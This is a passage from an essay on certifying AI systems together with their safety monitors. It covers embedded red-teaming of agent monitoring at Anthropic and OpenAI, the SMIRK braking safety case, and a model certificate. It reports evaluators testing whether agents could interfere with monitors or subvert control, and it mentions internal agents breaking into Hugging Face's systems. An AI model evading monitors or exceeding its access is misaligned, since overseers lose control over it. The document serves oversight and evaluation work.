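Evaluators would also receive any other information they requested, unless the developer gave them a specific reason for refusing. The main argument for working inside the company is that monitoring depends on details of the live system. A developer could build a copy for outside testing, but evaluators would struggle to verify that it matched the original, which would keep changing.

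Developers have reason to hesitate before giving outside evaluators access, since evaluators may learn trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising access and requiring a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Some American bank examiners already face a one-year restriction on working for banks they have supervised. A voluntary scheme also exposes participating developers to bad publicity and legal claims that they could avoid by refusing, which is a good argument for eventually making such assessments compulsory.

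### The exercises of 2026

In the first embedded exercise, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the company's monitoring and security for internal agents (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to its systems and made staff available for questions. Anthropic received a 26-page report, and some METR staff received a redacted version. METR published a short account in March and more detailed findings in May.

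The second was at OpenAI. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of work by Rein and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They estimated how much agent activity OpenAI monitored and examined whether the monitoring would still work if an agent tried to interfere with it. They could read OpenAI's code, its internal documents, and the monitors' instructions and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They gave a 61-page report to OpenAI's researchers and security staff and published an outline in October.

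Apollo Research's work on Claude Code's monitor was narrower. *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes three kinds of test: failures inserted into real coding sessions, existing benchmarks, and interactive attacks. Apollo gave Anthropic specific recommendations but published only general lessons. One lesson is that a monitor's developer must decide what counts as a user's permission. This was also the difficulty in many of the misses that Anthropic examined.

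A longer exercise at OpenAI began in November. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work there for four months, with access limited to agreed areas. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert control, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

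Apollo is one of four organisations with such agreements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) states that they can publish independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Anthropic has gone further with METR. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that six METR staff now have employee-like access, and that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports.

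### How close this comes to composite assessment

The exercises most closely resemble composite assessment in their use of the developer's real monitoring system. A laboratory that tested a monitor outside that system could measure how well it judged transcripts, but could not find out which transcripts would reach it. Rein and Kaufman could investigate both the monitor and how it was connected to agents.

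The two METR exercises did not measure how often a particular agent and monitor fail together. The share of activity that OpenAI monitors is one part of that calculation, but searching for ways to defeat the monitoring reveals more about which failures are possible than about how often they happen. Such a search can find serious faults quickly, but when it finds few, that result depends heavily on the searchers' skill and time. Rein took part in both exercises, so the second may have repeated some of the first one's oversights.

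Evaluators may also miss problems that arise when a new model is paired with an existing monitor. Apollo plans to test monitors on a schedule separate from model releases, and to retest when a developer releases a new monitor or when models become riskier. This is efficient, but neither condition would clearly have prompted a retest in the driving study by Terrosi and colleagues, where crashes rose after a safer controller was paired with an unchanged monitor. A small test of each major new model together with its monitor would close this gap.

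The early exercises also left out much of the combined system. METR's exercises on internal agents did not cover safeguards on public products, such as the rerouting in Fable 5. Charnock and colleagues recommend that future assessments also cover escalation and human review, which help determine whether an alarm prevents harm.

Each result also applies only to the system as it was at a particular time. Rein and Kaufman assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July and excluded changes already in progress. They published three months later, when their description no longer matched the system in use. Stating the assessment date clearly is good practice, and a certificate would need to do the same, but a buyer in October could not treat the result as current.

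Evaluators sometimes depend on machine-learned tools themselves. In an investigation at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research examined how internal agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The AI-assisted work cost roughly $400,000. The agents' output served as evidence, as an explainer's output does in a safety case, so their error rates mattered too.

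These assessments also differ from certification in how independent the evaluators are. METR and Apollo are separate from the companies they assess, but those companies decide whether to give them access and on what terms. Apollo also sells a monitoring product, Watcher, which it expects to improve using lessons from its tests. This gives Apollo useful expertise, but a certification body would have to manage the commercial interest.

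Evaluators have good reason to keep some findings private, because a detailed account of a monitor's faults could help someone exploit them. Smart-card laboratories also keep sensitive reports confidential, but a certification body reviews their work. No comparable body reviews METR's or Apollo's full reports, so the public has to rely on the evaluator's summary. Apollo has the right to describe the limits of its access, which helps readers see what it did not test.

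Charnock and colleagues mention that developers could have the right to withdraw before publication. That would reassure worried developers but could badly distort the public record. Suppose evaluators complete ten assessments and find serious problems in four. If the developers in three of those four cases withdraw, readers see seven reports, only one of which describes serious problems. The apparent rate of serious problems falls from 40% to 14%. Developers and evaluators could limit this distortion by announcing every assessment when it begins, so that readers could tell when a report is missing.

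## Writing a certificate for the combined system

Evaluators who work inside AI companies publish whatever their agreements allow, but buyers who want to compare certified products need the same information about each one. The AI Act sets a minimum for high-risk systems that an outside body assesses. The European Commission's text of *Annex VII* requires the certificate to name the provider, identify the system, and state the conclusions of the examination and any conditions for the certificate's validity. An assessor could meet these requirements without reporting how often the monitor misses the system's failures. The safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system, contains much of the information that these requirements leave out.

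### The SMIRK safety case

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, present a complete safety case for the learned part of an emergency brake that protects pedestrians on rural roads. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, and RISE, the Swedish research institute that publishes its code, forbids using it in real vehicles. It works in four steps:

1. A radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds.
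2. A neural network, the pedestrian detector, looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, compresses that part of the image and tries to rebuild it. It learned to do this on the training images, so it rebuilds unfamiliar objects badly. If the error is too large, SMIRK ignores the detection.
4. A few fixed rules exclude impossible cases, such as flying pedestrians. If the detection passes, the car brakes as hard as it can.

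The safety requirement is that the car brakes if and only if it is about to hit a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues assign the "if" to the pedestrian detector, which has to avoid missing pedestrians, and the "only if" to the anomaly detector, which has to prevent "ghost braking" for other objects. The anomaly detector can therefore only stop the car from braking, so if it wrongly rejects a real pedestrian, the car does not brake.

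Engineers who had not helped develop the pedestrian detector tested it with and without the anomaly detector, on images that the developers had never used:

| | Detector alone | With anomaly detector | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% | 0.1% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% | 7% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% | 3% |

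The pedestrian detector alone exceeded the limit on false detections, so the safety case depends on combining it with the anomaly detector. The anomaly detector removed 307 of the pedestrian detector's 330 false detections within 80 metres. But it also rejected real pedestrians in 2,762 images, and 2,546 of these showed the same figure, a male construction worker. The pedestrian detector alone had missed this worker in 54 of about 67,600 images, and adding the anomaly detector raised that number to 2,600.

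Both networks had been trained on the same three pedestrian figures, none of them a construction worker. The anomaly detector probably classed the worker's clothes as anomalous, although the pedestrian detector still detected the worker. In an earlier test with two other figures, the anomaly detector had added only 20 misses. Testing it alone could also have revealed the problem, but only if the test had included the worker. The safety case's log of known errors covers hidden pedestrians, distant children and close-range images, but not the worker.

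Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. However, the written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, and they judge the results against a limit of 3%. The detector alone meets both limits, but the detector and its monitor together meet only the 3% limit.

The team also tested the complete system in simulated drives. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked for the simple shapes in 13 other scenarios. The worker appeared in four scenarios, too few to reveal a fault that affects about 4% of images. That fault could matter more than the percentage suggests, because once SMIRK rejects an object, it ignores that object in all later images.

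Several parts of the argument remain unproved. The hazard analysis treats a missed pedestrian as easier to correct than ghost braking, because the driver can still brake, but no drivers took part in the tests. The only objects tested besides pedestrians were simple shapes such as cones and pyramids, so the tests don't show whether the anomaly detector would reject a deer. The detector is off within 10 metres because it could not reliably distinguish cylinders from pedestrians at that range.

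The results also lack confidence intervals. If the images were independent trials, the 3.2% would be accurate to about 0.1 percentage points. But the images show only three pedestrian figures, often in consecutive frames, so the uncertainty is much larger.

### Versions, roles and responsibility

A composite certificate should start with the exact version of every component, because the joint results may not hold for any other combination. *Annex V* of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, already requires suppliers' declarations to identify the system unambiguously. The certificate should also record thresholds, instructions and the software that prepares the inputs. SMIRK's developers first gave the anomaly detector the whole camera image, and the background hid the differences it was meant to find. The detector could reject the shapes only after they cropped the image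 around the detected object. Removing that cropping step would disable the monitor without changing either network.

The list may need to include components that are not AI. *Towards Certification of Machine Learning-Based Distributed Systems* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cloud service with no built-in protection against breakdowns. The service is reliable only because the platform runs copies of it in several places, so a certificate of reliability has to cover the platform's settings.

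The next entry is the role of each overseeing tool and how far the safety claim depends on it, because the role determines which of the tool's errors are dangerous. In SMIRK, the car does not brake if the anomaly detector flags the image as unfamiliar. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2023) describes a similar pair of networks in which an unfamiliar image makes the car brake. A false alarm causes needless braking in that design, but in SMIRK it can leave a pedestrian unprotected. If the certificate gave only the anomaly detector's error rates, a buyer would not know which of these to expect.

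A joint certificate should name the company responsible for each component result and make the integrator responsible for the joint result. Some suppliers will object that joint certification blurs responsibility, because each can blame the other's component when the pair fails. The concern is realistic, since SMIRK's industrial partners were so reluctant to accept any suggestion of liability that the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what. Separate certificates blur responsibility more, because they make no one responsible for the joint failure rate.

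### Shared parts and the assessor's access

The supplier should declare any base models, training data, inputs and hardware that the components share, so that the assessor knows where to look for joint failures. SMIRK's two networks share a camera and training images. In Yuhas and Easwaran's system, the monitor and the pedestrian detector share a processor, so a slow monitor can delay the detector's output until it is too late to use.

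Suppliers may regard their base models and training data as trade secrets, but the public declaration can be brief. For example, "Both components come from the same base model" is useful even without the model's name. The supplier can show the assessor the details in confidence, as chip makers do under Common Criteria. If it refuses, the assessor should record whatever the supplier withholds as unverified and test the pair as if the components shared it.

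Secrecy is less of an obstacle to measuring joint failures, because the assessor can run both components on the same cases without seeing inside them. *GenOS* (2026) proposes a certificate that outsiders can check without necessarily seeing the prompts or the generated code. It covers replacing a model, prompt or tool in a code-writing system. For each guard, the certificate records a proof, an upper limit on how often the guard accepts bad output, or a statement that neither exists. The last option is worth copying, because readers could not otherwise tell that a monitor was untested.

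A certificate should also describe the access the assessor had, because finding no problems means more when the assessor could look for them properly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out levels of assurance and a list of access types that could standardise this entry. Under *Annex VII*, assessors can get full access to training and test data where they need it. They can examine the trained model only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. An assessor who suspects that a monitor shares a base model with the primary system may therefore first have to show that external tests cannot settle the question.

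### Component results and joint failures

The certificate should report results for each component as well as for the pair. Bensalem and colleagues recommend analysing the whole system first and its AI components afterwards, because analysing the components alone may miss risks from their interaction. An assessor can use the joint test to establish whether the pair is good enough, and the component tests to help locate the part to repair.

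The certificate's central entry is the number of the primary system's failures that the monitor missed, with a confidence interval and a breakdown by kind of failure. An estimate that assumes the two systems' errors are independent should not replace this count. Yuhas and Easwaran's risk formula makes that assumption for cases where both networks answer in time, on the grounds that the monitor was trained independently. Eckhardt and Lee's result shows why separate development does not justify it. The confidence interval also has to reflect the number of independent cases. For SMIRK, that would mean stating that the test images came from three figures in 1,848 scripted scenes.

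Only the combinations used in products need joint tests, which avoids the prohibitive expense of testing every possible combination. If each product uses one monitor, 40 products need only 40 joint tests, however many monitors are for sale. Each test must still include enough failures. Changing a threshold adds little work. Yuhas and Easwaran point out that testers can store the score each network gave every case and recalculate the results for any threshold without rerunning the networks. Their method of choosing the two designs together reduced estimated risk by up to 42.3% without using more computing power on average, so joint evaluation can also improve the product.

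The number of test conditions is harder to reduce. SMIRK's pedestrian scenarios have six settings, such as the pedestrian's appearance and the car's speed, which allow 2,430 combinations. The team chose 25 scenarios, intending to include every pair of settings at least once. But covering every pair takes at least 30 scenarios, because there are six pedestrian types and five walking directions. For example, the construction worker never walks straight towards or away from the car in the chosen scenarios. A certificate should list such gaps, including any combinations that the testers excluded as unrealistic.

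Composite assessment can also reuse earlier work. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) argues for monitors that can check many safety rules without retraining. Such a monitor estimates quantities like distance from an image, and a fixed calculation then applies whichever rule the user chooses. Evidence about its distance estimates is worth reusing across products, but the integrator has to test the monitor in the scenes where the new product's controller gets into trouble.

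### When the monitor fires, fails or is off

The certificate should describe what happens after the monitor raises a flag, because detecting a problem does not by itself prevent harm. When SMIRK's monitor raises a flag, the car leaves the braking to the driver, so the safety claim depends on how drivers respond, which nobody tested. If a flag sends a case to a human reviewer, the certificate should include the reviewer's success rate and the number of cases they can handle.

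Monitors also crash or return results too late. In Yuhas and Easwaran's design, a late result triggers no action, so the car relies on the pedestrian detector alone. A certificate for such a system should report how often this happens on the hardware the buyer will use. SMIRK's slowest result in the system tests took 52 milliseconds, within the 100 milliseconds its requirements allow.

Finally, the buyer needs the primary system's failure rate without the monitor, and a rule on whether the product may run without it. Operators sometimes turn off monitors that interrupt them too often. Some monitors also have gaps by design, such as SMIRK's within 10 metres, where the joint results do not apply.

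### Suspending the certificate and reporting afterwards

The European Commission's *Article 44* limits certificates under the AI Act to five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the uses the Act lists. The assessing body can suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements. The provider must report planned changes that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the changes need a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

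A composite certificate should name the events that suspend it, so that nobody has to argue about them later. These include the changes to either component that call for a retest, new conditions of use, and a miss rate in service above a stated limit.

A supplier that updates its product every week may object that the certificate would expire before the assessor had finished. Automation can partly solve this. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues, 2024) reports early experience with software that builds and maintains the evidence for a safety case, using an automated parking system as its example. Forster and colleagues also run their tests of AI models through an automated pipeline. Software can rerun known tests overnight, but it can't generate the new failures that a retest needs. An agent that handles 10,000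 tasks a week and fails on one in 100 produces about 100 failures, enough for a partial retest that would catch a large fall in coverage. If it fails on only one task in 10,000, it produces about one failure a week. The supplier of such an agent can keep the certified pair for sensitive uses and offer the weekly version without a certificate. Buyers should know that some products will change too fast to be certified.

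After deployment, the supplier should report flags, false alarms, outages, and failures found by other means. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that evidence from use should reveal when the assumptions behind earlier checks no longer hold. A monitor raises no flag when it misses a problem, so people also have to review a random sample of the cases it did not flag.

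### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. An image-reading system fails on 1,000 of 100,000 cases. The supplier of its monitor reports that it detects 95% of failures, so the buyer expects it to miss 50. On this system, the monitor catches 700 failures and misses 300.

The supplier's figure can still be accurate. Suppose the supplier tested the monitor on blurred images, which cause 600 of the system's 1,000 failures, and the monitor catches 570 of those. The other 400 failures involve rare objects, and the monitor catches only 130 of them.

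The developer then retrains the system, mostly improving its reading of blurred images:

| Per 100,000 cases | First version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on blurred images | 600, of which 30 missed | 168, of which 8 missed |
| Failures on rare objects | 400, of which 270 missed | 432, of which 292 missed |
| All failures | 1,000 | 600 |
| Missed failures predicted from separate certificates | 50 | 30 |
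| Missed failures counted | 300 | 300 |
| Miss rate, with 95% confidence interval | 30% (27–33%) | 50% (46–54%) |

Separate certificates would show the system's failure rate falling from 1.0% to 0.6% after the retraining, while the monitor's detection rate stayed at 95%. A buyer who multiplied each failure rate by the monitor's 5% miss rate would conclude that missed failures had fallen by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.03%. The buyer would underestimate missed failures sixfold before the retraining and tenfold after it.

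The joint counts show no improvement in missed failures. If each version was tested on a fresh set of cases, the true number could have changed by about 50 in either direction. The retraining still helps because reviewers have 400 fewer failures to correct and the system is safer whenever the monitor is off.

A composite certificate for the retrained version could read as follows, assuming that the monitor wrongly flags 2% of acceptable cases:

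| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Versions | Image reader 2.0; monitor 1.3 at threshold 0.6 |
| Role of the monitor | Sends suspected failures to a specialist; the safety claim depends on it |
| Shared parts | Both read the same image file; different base models and training data |
| Component results | Reader fails on 0.60% of cases (0.55–0.65%); monitor catches 95% of failures on blurred images and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable cases |
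| Joint failures | Monitor misses 300 of the reader's 600 failures, or 0.30% of all cases (0.27–0.34%) |
| Monitor fires, fails or is off | Specialist rereads flagged images; results wait if the monitor stops; operation without it is not allowed |
| Assessor's access | Ran both components and inspected training records; did not examine the monitor's internals |
| Suspended by | Retraining either component, a new type of camera, or more than 45 missed failures in a quarterly review |
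| Reporting | Quarterly review of 10,000 unflagged cases, in which about 31 missed failures are expected |

### When separate certificates are enough

The buyer in the example wrongly applied the 95% to failures that the monitor's supplier had never tested. Stated conditions of use could have prevented this. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes explicit contracts between components, in which the evidence for each component establishes its assumptions and guarantees. The rover's verified braking rule is well suited to such a contract, because an integrator can check the rule's assumptions about the distance measurements and the brakes without studying the controller.

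A learned monitor's contract is weaker but can still be useful. If the monitor is certified only to detect 95% of failures on blurred images, the buyer can count all failures on rare objects as missed. That gives at most about 430 missed failures per 100,000 cases for the first version (30 on blurred images and 400 on rare objects) and 440 for the retrained one (8 and 432). Both figures are too pessimistic, but a buyer who can tolerate 500 needs only a system certificate that divides failures by kind and a sample confirming that the monitor catches 95% of this system's failures on blurred images. A buyer whose limit is 350 needs the joint test.

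Separate certificates are also enough if the primary system is acceptable without the monitor and the monitor can't cause additional failures. In the example, a buyer who can accept 600 failures per 100,000 cases doesn't need the retrained system's monitor to catch any of them. SMIRK's anomaly detector doesn't meet the second condition, because it can overrule a correct decision to brake.
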